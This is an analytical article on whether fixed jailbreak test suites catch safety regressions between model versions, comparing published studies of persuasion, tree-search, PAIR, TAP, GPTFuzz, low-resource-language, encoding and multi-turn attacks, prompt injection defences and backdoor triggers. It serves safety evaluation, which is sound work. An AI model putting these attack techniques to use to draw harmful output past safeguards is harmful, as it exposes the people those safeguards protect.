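In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026), a search nearly erased the difference between two models. Software rewrote the system prompt to draw more dangerous replies to harmful questions from two public test sets, and another model scored the replies for danger from 0 to 1. With the original system prompt, the average score was 0.090 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and 0.645 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the strongest of three optimisers had rewritten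 the prompt, the scores were 0.792 for Qwen and 0.774 for Gemini. A team replacing Qwen with Gemini would see a severe regression in a fixed test with the original prompt, but a slight improvement under search.

The same search widened another gap, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. They scored 0.046 and 0.215 with the original prompt, and the difference grew from 0.169 to 0.276 after optimisation. These were separate models rather than versions of one, and the fixed test used harmful questions without jailbreaks. Still, the results show that a team can't infer a difference under search from a difference on fixed prompts, or the reverse.

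### Is the model weaker or the attacker stronger?

A team that compares its latest search with the one it ran before the previous release may have changed attackers in the meantime, perhaps to a newer model that writes better prompts. If S is the attack success rate for a given model and attacker, the difference between the two searches has two parts:

S(new model, new attacker) − S(old model, old attacker) = [S(new model, new attacker) − S(old model, new attacker)] + [S(old model, new attacker) − S(old model, old attacker)]

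The first bracket is the effect of the update, measured with the new attacker, and the second is the effect of changing attackers. Both brackets contain the new attacker's success rate against the old model, so a team that hasn't measured that rate cannot separate the two effects.

The two effects can also cancel out. Suppose the old attacker broke the old version on 10% of goals and would break the new version on 15%. If the team has switched to a cheaper attacker that is only two thirds as successful, it will measure 10% again and see no regression. Frozen prompts could still reveal the regression.

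### AI4I's comparison of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), shows that a simple documented technique and a search can give different results for the same update. Franco attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, from privacy to child safety. An open-weight model without the usual refusals wrote most of the attacks.

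In the persuasion attack, the attacker rewrote each goal once, using strategies such as an appeal to authority, without feedback from the target. In tree search, it wrote several versions of a prompt and developed the promising ones for up to three rounds. A third method refined prompts after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. The fourth applied six fixed templates, including encodings and role-play. AI4I used only persuasion and tree search on Fable 5.1. It abandoned the refinement method because of its cost and did not run the templates.

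A fast model scored the replies while an attack ran. Five judge models from different companies then checked each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, all goals | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, all goals | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
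| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Fixed templates, all attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Persuasion succeeded on 33 goals against Fable 5 and 597 against Fable 5.1, about 18 times as many. So Fable 5.1 failed on at least 564 goals where Fable 5 had resisted persuasion. Tree search succeeded on 393 goals against Fable 5 and 685 against Fable 5.1, less than twice as many.

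A team that ran only the tree search would have noticed some deterioration, but it could easily have attributed much of it to Fable 5.1 giving fewer empty replies. The rates in the table imply that Fable 5 answered about 52% of the tree-search prompts and Fable 5.1 about 73%, counting any text as an answer, including a written refusal. If Fable 5.1 had answered that often but its answers had been no more harmful than Fable 5's, its success rate would have been about 7.1%, so more than half of the rise from 5.02% to 8.75% could come from fewer empty replies. The same calculation for persuasion gives about 0.55%, so fewer empty replies explain almost none of the rise to 7.63%.

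The rates for answered prompts help to locate the change, but they are not necessarily the fairer comparison. If the empty replies came from the model's safeguards, the rates for all goals better measure what an attacker can obtain, because an empty reply gives an attacker no help. The rates for answered prompts are better if technical faults caused the empty replies. Anthropic says it adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, which may account for some of the extra replies. The two models also answered different selections of prompts, so their rates for answered prompts are not directly comparable.

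The tree search also missed goals on which persuasion succeeded. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion succeeded on 160 criminal and economic goals, and tree search succeeded on 115 from the same list. So for at least 45 goals, one persuasive prompt worked where a search of up to three rounds failed. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each method ran only once per goal, but they show that more effort doesn't guarantee better coverage.

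Simple saturation can't explain why tree search showed the smaller rise, because the search failed on more than 90% of goals against both versions. Saturation may still have occurred on the easier goals. The attacker could rewrite its prompts after a refusal, so it may already have broken those goals on Fable 5 despite that model's strong resistance to a single persuasive message. Losing that resistance would then have less effect on the search's success rate.

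### How much the study supports

The fall in resistance to persuasion is too large to be sampling noise, and it appears however many judges had to agree. When one judge's vote was enough, the combined success rate for persuasion and tree search attacks was 4.45% for Fable 5 and 9.91% for Fable 5.1. When all five had to agree, the rates were 0.82% and 4.11%. Fable 5.1 also looked worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 looked worse when one or two votes were enough.

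Franco also re-judged the earlier results with the new judges and the stricter rule. In AI4I's first edition (June 2026), three judges decided by majority, and tree search broke Opus 4.8 on 11.51% of goals and Fable 5 on 6.10%. Re-judging lowered these rates to 8.52% and 5.02%. Comparing the old figure for Fable 5 with the new one for Fable 5.1 would have understated the rise. No one has checked a large sample by hand. In a small sample that Franco checked by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal or a caution, but most of these went on to give the harmful content.

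The main weakness is that AI4I changed the attacker model. Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1. Both were modified not to refuse. Franco acknowledges that the change makes the size of the regression uncertain, but gives three reasons to think it doesn't explain the whole regression. First, the two attackers are similar in size and lineage. Second, a stronger attacker should not make any category look safer, yet success on child-safety goals under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Third, a stronger attacker should help every method about equally, but success rose far more under persuasion.

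That last argument is the weakest. The paper's limitations section gives the tree-search gap among answered prompts as "exactly zero", but the table lists rates of 9.74% and 12.07%, a gap of 2.33 points. The rates still rise very unevenly, by a factor of about 1.2 for tree search and nearly 14 for persuasion. But there is little reason to expect an even effect. A clumsy attacker using tree search can try several prompts and learn from the replies, whereas persuasion relies on a single prompt, so a better writer could make much more difference there.

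Switching attackers could explain the whole result only if it raised the number of goals that persuasion breaks on Fable 5 from 33 to about 600. That seems unlikely for two models of similar size. Even if the new attacker were three times as successful, it would break only about 100 goals. The evidence therefore favours a real regression under persuasion, but not necessarily an 18-fold one.

The tree-search result is harder to interpret because AI4I also changed the scorer. On Fable 5, a separate model scored the replies during the search and decided when to stop, while on Fable 5.1 the attacker did both. The judges confirmed 59.9% of the apparent successes on Fable 5 and 93.8% of those on Fable 5.1. This implies that about 260 searches on Fable 5 stopped at a success the judges later rejected, compared with about 45 on Fable 5.1. Some of the 260 might have found a real success if they had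 continued. In the extreme case that all did, Fable 5's rate would have been about 8.4%, close to Fable 5.1's 8.75%. But the attacker may have missed harmful replies from Fable 5.1, which the judges would then never have seen.

There is little other evidence on Fable 5.1. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the study. It reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is compatible with many less serious ones. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the company's safety report, notes slightly worse results on single-message safety tests. It also describes a relative weakness of the related model Mythos 5.1, which tends to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. This is consistent with the persuasion result, since the strategies used included appeals to authority, but it does not confirm a change from Fable 5.

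The study also does not show whether a fixed set of prompts would have caught the regression. Persuasion is a documented technique, but the attacker reworded it for every goal, and the fixed templates had barely worked on the two older models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives counts of working jailbreaks from the bug-bounty company 0DIN: 130 for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because testers lost access to the model early. The counts match AI4I's finding that Fable 5 was more resistant than Opus 4.8, but they don't include Fable 5.1.

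AI4I could settle much of this with the prompts it already has. Its software logs every attempt, so the institute could send Fable 5.1 the exact persuasion prompts it sent to Fable 5. The attacker wrote them without seeing any replies, so Fable 5 did not influence their wording. If Fable 5.1 failed on several hundred of them, the new attacker could not be the cause. Franco suggests running the new attacker against Fable 5, which would supply the missing measurement, but AI4I has not yet done so.

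## Have fixed test sets caught real regressions?

Fixed test sets have caught sharp drops in resistance when researchers ran the same harmful questions and documented attacks on successive versions of a model. In the clearest case, from 2024, a new version of GPT-4 stopped far fewer attacks of one type than the version before it. But similar tests have also shown large improvements that attackers could partly undo by rewording their prompts. Two related studies also got very different results from the same attacks on what was apparently the same model.

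### Two updates that weakened GPT models

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), since extended to newer models, compared ten versions of OpenAI's GPT models. The researchers asked a set of forbidden questions plainly and then through three documented attack methods. GPTFuzz randomly alters jailbreak templates written by people. PAIR uses one language model to write a prompt, read the target's reply and improve the prompt. TAP works similarly but follows several lines of attack at once and drops prompts that look unlikely to succeed.

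GPT-4 judged the replies. The table gives the rejection rate, the share of questions that did not get a harmful answer, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Plain questions | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3% | 14.4% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100.0% | 56.2% | 36.3% | 38.7% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7% | 20.6% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
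| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2% | 33.8% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4% | 13.7% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1% | 45.6% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9% | 55.0% | 22.5% | 35.0% |

Between January and April 2024, GPT-4's rejection rate under GPTFuzz fell by 40 percentage points. Nearly all the rates in the table are multiples of 1/160, which suggests a set of 160 questions. If so, GPT-4 rejected about 86 questions under GPTFuzz in January and 22 in April, so at least 64 must have flipped from pass to fail. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop that large, and it can't easily explain the drop on plain questions, from about 136 rejections to 111. But the rejection rate fell by only 4.7 points under PAIR and 6.8 under TAP, and with 160 questions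 either drop could be due to chance. A suite built from those two methods alone would have missed the regression.

GPT-3.5 became less resistant to all three attacks between November 2023 and January 2024, and again the largest fall was under GPTFuzz. GPTFuzz starts from templates written by people, so it is the closest of the three to a collection of familiar jailbreaks. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that its prompts are easy to recognise. Averaged over eight models, a small program that screens incoming prompts cut GPTFuzz's attack success rate from 55% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 61% to 53%. If OpenAI had loosened some defence against familiar templates, the result would look much like the GPT-4 update of April 2024. This explanation is a guess, but a suite of known attacks is well suited to detecting such a change.

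Liu and colleagues do not discuss the largest fall in the table, which is between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because they treat the two as separate families. From the April version of GPT-4 to the first GPT-4o, released a month later, the rejection rate fell from 63.4% to 10.6% under PAIR and from 71.9% to 21.3% under TAP, but rose by eight points under GPTFuzz. Two updates later, GPT-4o still resisted PAIR and TAP far less than any of the four GPT-4 versions had. A team that compares versions only within a product line would report steady improvement from May to November 2024.

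### When the same model is both better and worse

The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was unusually hard to jailbreak, but it was also bad at following instructions. When asked whether a short text was positive or negative, it gave the right label only 18.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the June version and 74.2% for the January one. It often did not use the answer format the researchers specified. Many jailbreaks rely on the model carrying out long instructions, so its trouble following instructions may have made it harder to attack. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that OpenAI's new safety measures made it more resistant to jailbreaks but worse at other tasks.

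The January version recovered most of the accuracy and lost most of the extra resistance. It was a regression from November, but compared with June it was about as good under PAIR and TAP and better in the other two tests. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the general model name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June version to the January one, so customers who used that name never had the November version. Customers who had chosen the November version and then moved to January lost protection.

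Chu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under their general names every two weeks. When GPT-3.5 switched to a new version, success rates fell for every attack method except PAIR. The new version blocked most hand-written jailbreaks and most attacks that disguise the request, for example by encoding it, but success rates for GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP changed comparatively little. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the same two versions, with rejection rates almost unchanged under PAIR and TAP and about 11 points higher under GPTFuzz. A team should therefore keep results for every version that customers still use and compare each new version with all of them.

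Regular tests can also show when a hosted model has changed. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI makes some updates without telling users. They ran ordinary classification tasks every week in early 2024, because running all the attacks each week would have taken too long. In the week of the switch, accuracy on plainly worded questions fell on three of the five tasks and rose on another. Changes like these are a quick signal to run the safety suite, though the scores don't measure safety themselves.

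Small changes in results are harder to interpret. Throughout the tests by Chu and colleagues, GPT-4's general name pointed to the June 2023 version, yet two attacks became slightly less effective. OpenAI may have made minor changes under the same version name, or the results may have varied by chance from one test to the next.

### The same attacks, with different results

The two research teams share several members, and they appear to have used the same 160 questions and similar grading instructions. Both attacked GPT-4, apparently the June 2023 version. The figures for Liu and colleagues in this table are 100% minus their rejection rates.

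| Attack on GPT-4 | Success rate, Chu and colleagues | Success rate, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 41% | 79% |
| PAIR | 80% | 50% |
| TAP | 71% | 38% |

GPTFuzz was the least successful of the three attacks in one study and the most successful in the other. Its results differed by 38 points between the studies, nearly as much as the regression between the January and April versions of GPT-4. Different limits on the number of attempts or different attacker models could explain the gap. A team that compares its old version's score from one study with its new version's score from another could find a false regression, or miss a real one, solely because the studies used different methods.

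The studies also disagree about whether an update made the model safer. Both ran GPTFuzz against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and its 8-billion-parameter successor in Llama 3. Chu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate fell from 41% to 31%. But Liu and colleagues found that the rejection rate fell from 76.2% to 68.1%, which makes the newer model look weaker.

Liu and colleagues also don't make clear how much of the test they kept fixed. They say they generated attacks with other models and then tried them on each version, which would mean every version got the same prompts. But they also say the jailbreak methods used the target's replies to refine each prompt, which would produce new prompts for each version. In that case only the questions and the attack techniques stayed the same, and some of the differences between versions may be due to luck in finding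 prompts that worked. Luck is unlikely to explain a 40-point fall across 160 questions, but it could explain much smaller falls.

Liu and colleagues also report that the 7-billion-parameter version of the original Llama, which had no safety training, rejected 96.9% of the plain questions. It probably didn't refuse them but produced text that the judge found useless, since a model without chat training often continues a question instead of answering it. If the rejection rate includes such failures, an update that makes a model more capable can lower the rate and look like a loss of safety.

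That does not seem to explain GPT-4's loss of resistance in April 2024, because the April version was also worse than its predecessors on most of the classification tasks. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 85.9% for the January version, when both were given a few worked examples.

The two studies differ on Llama 2 even for plain questions. Chu and colleagues judged 31% of its answers harmful, while Liu and colleagues recorded none. Chu and colleagues checked their judge against three human labellers. It agreed with the majority label on 94.84% of 640 replies, whereas a search for refusal phrases agreed on only 75.63%.

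Huang and colleagues made their judge's test harder by removing every reply that contained a standard refusal phrase. The judge splits each reply into short passages, keeps those relevant to the harmful question, and uses only them to classify whether the reply answers it. Its labels matched human labels on 97.27% of 330 replies. Filtering out irrelevant passages could help when comparing versions, because an update may change how much irrelevant text surrounds an answer. However, all 330 replies came from GPT-4o mini, so the result does not show that the judge is equally accurate on two different versions.

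The type of question also matters, and a score for the whole set doesn't show it. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, eight models answered plain questions about political activities 86% of the time, but questions about terrorism only 8% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues later judged most of what appear to be the same political questions borderline or harmless. Since each category has ten questions, the 25 or so additional plain questions that GPT-4 answered in April 2024 could all belong to three mild categories, and the change would be no cause for alarm. If many of them were about terrorism and physical harm, it would be a serious regression.

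Developers can check more easily because they can read the replies, as Google's reviewers did for Gemini 2.5. Without a similar review of GPT-4's replies, the fall under GPTFuzz is strong evidence that the model resisted less, but weaker evidence of how much more harm it could have done.

### An improvement that new wording partly undid

Most early comparisons found that old jailbreaks worked less well on newer model versions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They tried a selection on three versions of GPT-3.5, using 390 questions in 13 categories. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, used the same questions and versions. He tried the 24 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues had paired with each question, and counted the attack on that question as successful if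 any of them worked.

Takemoto also tested a method that writes new attacks for each version. It asks the target model to reword a harmful question in less offensive language, then sends the result back as a new question. The method gets up to 25 attempts, almost the same number as the hand-written prompts.

| Attack success rate on GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
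| Plain questions (Shen and colleagues) | 41.0% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Average jailbreak from the main online communities (Shen and colleagues) | 68.5% | 67.1% | 10.3% |
| Best jailbreak from those communities (Shen and colleagues) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 47.7% |
| Any of 24 hand-written jailbreaks (Takemoto) | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
| New attacks for each version (Takemoto) | Over 80% | Over 80% | 81.0% |

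Over eight months, the average jailbreak's success rate fell from two in three to one in ten, but a team that tested only plain questions would have seen no change. By November, adding an old jailbreak to a question made the model much less likely to answer it. Shen and colleagues found that the November version refused even simple arithmetic when it came with one of these jailbreaks, so the model was probably reacting to the jailbreak's wording.

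They therefore reworded the jailbreaks in several ways. Translating them into Chinese and back raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 34.4%, and introducing typing errors, the most effective rewording, raised it to 38.8%. Both rates are well below the 68.5% of March and slightly below the 41.6% for plain questions, so on average even the reworded jailbreaks did not help an attacker. But an attacker can try many prompts and needs only one good one, and the best reworded jailbreaks did help. One form of rewording raised the highest success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%.

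Even before the rewording, some prompts worked far more often than average. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 jailbreaks from smaller online communities. On the November version, these jailbreaks had an average success rate of 16.2%, but three worked on more than 80% of questions. A team should look at its most successful prompts as well as the average, since three such prompts barely affect the average of a large suite.

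In Takemoto's tests, GPT-3.5 seemed to improve only against the old, hand-written prompts. Their success rate fell by 26 points over the two updates, while that of the new attacks stayed above 80%. The difference was greatest on the more dangerous questions. In the six categories of fraud, hate speech, illegal activity, malware, physical harm and privacy violations, the hand-written prompts succeeded on about 14% of questions against the November version, and the new attacks on about 74%. The hand-written prompts' overall success rate of 51.3% comes in large part from questions that ask for legal opinions, financial advice or political campaign material, which GPT-3.5 often answered without any jailbreak.

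The updates may still have helped against new attacks, because in Takemoto's method the target writes the attacks, so each update changes the attacker along with the defender. When Gemini-Pro rewrote the questions instead, the success rate against the November version was 65.1%, 16 points lower than when GPT-3.5 rewrote them itself. If each new version was harder to fool but better at rewriting, the two effects could have cancelled out. Having Gemini-Pro write the attacks on all three versions would have separated them.

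The two studies' results are also hard to reconcile. Shen and colleagues found a jailbreak that worked on 99.7% of questions in June 2023, yet 24 jailbreaks from the same collection succeeded on only 66.1% of questions when Takemoto tried them. His judge may have been stricter, or the 24 prompts paired with a question may not always have included the best ones. Shen and colleagues saw almost no change in the average jailbreak's success between March and June, while Takemoto saw a fall of 11 points. Both found that hand-written jailbreaks were much less effective by November, but they differ on when the decline began and how large it was.

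### Old techniques that began to work

Chu and colleagues ran 17 attack methods against comparable versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Their results can be used to compare successive versions of Llama, although that was not their aim. The table gives the attack success rates for some of these methods.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
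| Plain questions | 31% | 39% | 39% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks, average of three | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| Encoding combined with instructions on how to answer | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| Encoding alone | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| TAP | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| Average of all methods | 36% | 29% | 26% |

The average success rate fell by ten points over the two releases, and hand-written jailbreaks no longer worked at all. But the success rate of the Zulu translations rose from 8% to 21%, and that of the combined encoding attack rose from 6% to 21%. With 160 questions, each attack went from about 10 successes to more than 30, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance. A team that looked only at the average, or only at hand-written prompts, would have approved both updates without noticing these increases.

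The likely cause is that the models became more capable. Chu and colleagues found that most disguised requests worked best on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they argue that weaker models fail to understand such requests. Llama 2 may likewise have resisted the Zulu questions because it couldn't understand them rather than because it recognised them as harmful. An attack that fails for this reason belongs in a regression suite even if it has never worked on the developer's models, because it may work on a later version that can understand the language or code.

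Nguyen and colleagues found that some replies merely translated the question. Chu and colleagues instructed their judge to reject such replies, so the rise in Zulu successes probably did not come from them.

It is less certain that the change made Llama 3.1 more dangerous. Both attacks still succeeded less often than plain questions, which drew harmful answers 39% of the time. The regression was serious if the Zulu translations got the model to answer questions on terrorism or malware that it refused in English, but they gave attackers nothing new if they worked only on questions it would have answered in English. The team would need question-by-question results to tell which was the case.

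The searches gave less warning than the old techniques did. PAIR and TAP succeeded 41% to 48% of the time on all three models, and neither revealed a weakness in low-resource languages. Both methods write their attacks in ordinary prose, and they were unlikely to try Zulu when other approaches worked nearly half the time. A fixed set can fill this gap in coverage if someone reads the results for each technique separately.

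### Would a suite detect damage of a known size?

These studies show that fixed sets can catch regressions, but not how often they miss them, because nobody knew beforehand which versions were weaker. The regressions were also large. GPT-4 went from resisting GPTFuzz on more than half of the questions to about one in seven, and 160 questions were more than enough to detect that. They would also have been enough to detect the loss of resistance to persuasion from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The rates that AI4I measured imply about one successful attack in 160 on the older model and 12 on the newer one. For smaller changes in well-defended models, 160 questions may be too few.

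A team can deliberately weaken a copy of its own model to estimate what its suite would miss. It could fine-tune the copy, or train it further, on a small set of examples that includes some harmful answers. It could also test a copy after quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and may alter its behaviour. The team can then see whether plain questions or known jailbreaks reveal the change first.

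Suppose the old version resists all 500 prompts in a suite. Six negative flips are then enough for McNemar's test to detect a regression. If the damage gives each prompt a 1.6% chance of working, six or more will flip about 80% of the time. If the chance is 0.5%, that will happen only about 4% of the time, and the team will usually conclude that nothing has changed.

A backdoored model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. Such a model could pass every test in a suite, however large, if none of the tests contains the trigger. An attack search would probably miss the backdoor too, unless it happened to try the trigger or the model's replies contained clues to it.

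The most informative experiment would run a fixed suite and a fresh search for attacks on the same set of deliberately damaged models. Takemoto and Chu et al. came close by running both hand-written prompts and newly generated attacks on the same versions. But those versions were ordinary releases, so neither method could be checked against a known amount of damage.

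## What does a team miss if it tests only documented attacks?

A team that tests only documented attacks can make two different errors. It can underestimate the risk, concluding that a model is hard to break when new attacks would break it easily, though this error alone doesn't hide a regression. It can also miss a regression, concluding that the new version is as safe as the old one when it has become easier to break.

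Suppose documented attacks succeed 2% of the time against both the old and the new version. If adaptive attacks succeed 40% of the time against both, the suite badly understates the danger but correctly shows no change from the update. If adaptive attacks succeed 10% of the time against the old version and 40% against the new one, the suite also misses a serious regression. A suite that understates the danger can still detect a regression, as long as its error stays the same across the update. We can't tell from most published evidence whether it does, because researchers usually test only one version of each model or defence.

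### Twelve defences that looked almost unbreakable

The best-known evidence that developers can underestimate attack success comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, based on fixed sets of old attacks or on weak automated attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

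They tested ten of the twelve against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. Two of these defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Success rates were as low as 1% with the fixed attacks built into a public benchmark, but above 95% against both defences with an adaptive attack on the same benchmark.

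The other two defences target jailbreaks. One adds an optimised prompt, and adaptive attacks against it succeeded on 98% of HarmBench's harmful behaviours. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains the model further, and adaptive attacks against it succeeded on 100%. Some defences did a little better. For example, PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, let through 71% of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they followed each developer's own test procedure and picked the attack most likely to work in each case. The size of the gap is still convincing, and they checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely fooled the automated judge. However, the study doesn't measure how results change between an old version of a defence and a new one.

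A fixed test can mislead a team about one kind of update, adding a defence to an existing model. The test would show a large improvement from a defence called Data Sentinel, but under adaptive attack, a model with the defence did about as badly as a model without it. A team that trusted the fixed test would therefore have reported progress where there was almost none, which is a different error from missing a regression.

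A later study of prompt injection, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), found a similar gap on a small open-weight model. Adaptive attacks still succeeded in up to 50% of cases against the defences that did best against fixed attacks. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which took more resources to run, covered only 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Half of those 40 is about 5% of the full 420, so the rate on the full set could be anywhere from about 5% upwards, and part of the gap comes from the choice of cases.

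### Attacks that take more than one message

Many fixed suites, including the MLCommons benchmark, send a single message and judge a single reply, so they miss attacks that develop over a conversation. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues, mainly at Scale AI, hired experienced testers to attack four defences built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The testers could hold a conversation with the model and had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful behaviours. If the first tester succeeded only partly, a second started afresh, and reviewers could send a doubtful success to a third.

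For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-message attacks and counted a behaviour as broken if any of the six worked. On the three defences where the researchers could run both kinds of attack, the testers still broke between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points more of the behaviours. More than 91% of the testers' successes took more than one message.

This comparison changes several things at once. The testers were people rather than software, had several messages rather than one, and could adjust how random the model's replies were. Li and colleagues urge caution for these reasons and suggest a future experiment that limits human testers to one message. Some of the six automated attacks also revised their prompts, so the study does not compare old attacks with new ones. It shows that single-message tests gave a poor estimate of how well these defences resisted people.

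One of its results comes closer to showing a missed change. A defence called Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than an earlier defence from the same research group, but the testers broke Cygnet more often, succeeding on 70.4% of behaviours. A developer who replaced the earlier defence with Cygnet would have seen an improvement against automated attacks and a regression against the testers. The evidence is weak, though, because Cygnet's automated results came from its developers' own paper, which reported no successful attacks.

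The network equipment company Cisco ran a larger comparison on newer models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five developers, sending each model 2,006 single-message prompts. They also made 6,986 conversation attacks in total, adapting their messages to the models' replies. The table gives the attack success rates for nine models. The single-message rates for the Nova models were calculated by adding Cisco's published differences to the conversation rates.

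| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

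The two tests ranked the models differently. Nova 2 Lite came twelfth with single messages and first in conversation. Attacks succeeded less often in conversation against all three Nova models, but four times as often against Gemini 3 Pro. The difference between a model's two rates combines the effect of conversation with the effect of different content, because the single prompts and the conversations contained different material, and Cisco had deliberately included prompts known to work well. The lower rates therefore don't show that longer conversations make Nova models safer. The change in ranking is more informative, since every model faced the same two tests.

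Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that products usually add. They describe their report as a snapshot, and it mainly shows that a team can misjudge how safe a model is at a given time. But their figures include a few pairs of related models, which allow a rough check on changes in safety.

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the single-message rate fell from 4.74% to 2.74%, too large a drop to be chance with 2,006 prompts per model. The conversation rate rose slightly, from 23.50% to 24.68%. If Cisco divided the attacks evenly, each model faced about 466, and the true change could be anywhere from a four-point fall to a seven-point rise. So the single-message results suggest progress, but the conversation results don't confirm it.

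From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the conversation rate rose from 11.16% to 16.20%. If the attacks were independent, a difference that large would appear by chance about 2.5% of the time. But they were not independent, because each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, so the rise only hints at a regression. The single-message rate rose by at most 1.45 points, since no Claude model in the study exceeded 3.64%.

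Grok offers a cleaner comparison because the same model ran with its reasoning mode on and off. If a developer switched the default from on to off, the single-message rate would rise by about 10 points and the conversation rate by about 45. The single-message test would detect the change but badly understate its size.

Cisco recommends holding back a release if any of the three most successful single-message techniques, or any of the three weakest topics, gets more than three points worse. This rule covers the areas where models are already weak, so it can miss a technique that rarely worked before the update. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, Zulu translations succeeded 8% of the time against Llama 2, far below the 36% average for all methods, so they would not have been among the three most successful techniques. Against Llama 3.1, they succeeded 21% of the time.

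### When a fixed test rates two models as equal

Two 2026 studies of consistency training come much closer to showing a missed regression. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the plain request inside it, which it would normally refuse. Each study tested its trained models against both fixed attacks and an attacker trained separately on each model.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares BCT, an existing method that trains the model to copy refusals written in advance, with OPCT, a new method that has the model write its own answers during training and corrects them word by word. The fixed test used about 100 prompts, each tried once. The trained attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful goals, in eight sessions of five rounds. The other study,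 *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), compared BCT with ACT, which trains the model's internal states to match those produced by the plain request.

Neither study compares an old release with a new one. But a developer could release a model trained with OPCT or ACT and later replace it with one trained with BCT, perhaps because BCT is simpler to run. The table presents the results as if a developer had made this switch, with the attack success rate before it on the left of each arrow and the rate after it on the right.

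| Model and switch | Fixed attacks | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, OPCT to BCT | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 16.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, OPCT to BCT | 0.0% → 4.1% | 1.2% → 12.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT to BCT | 1.1% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ACT to BCT | 0.0% → 18.4% | 0% → 30% |
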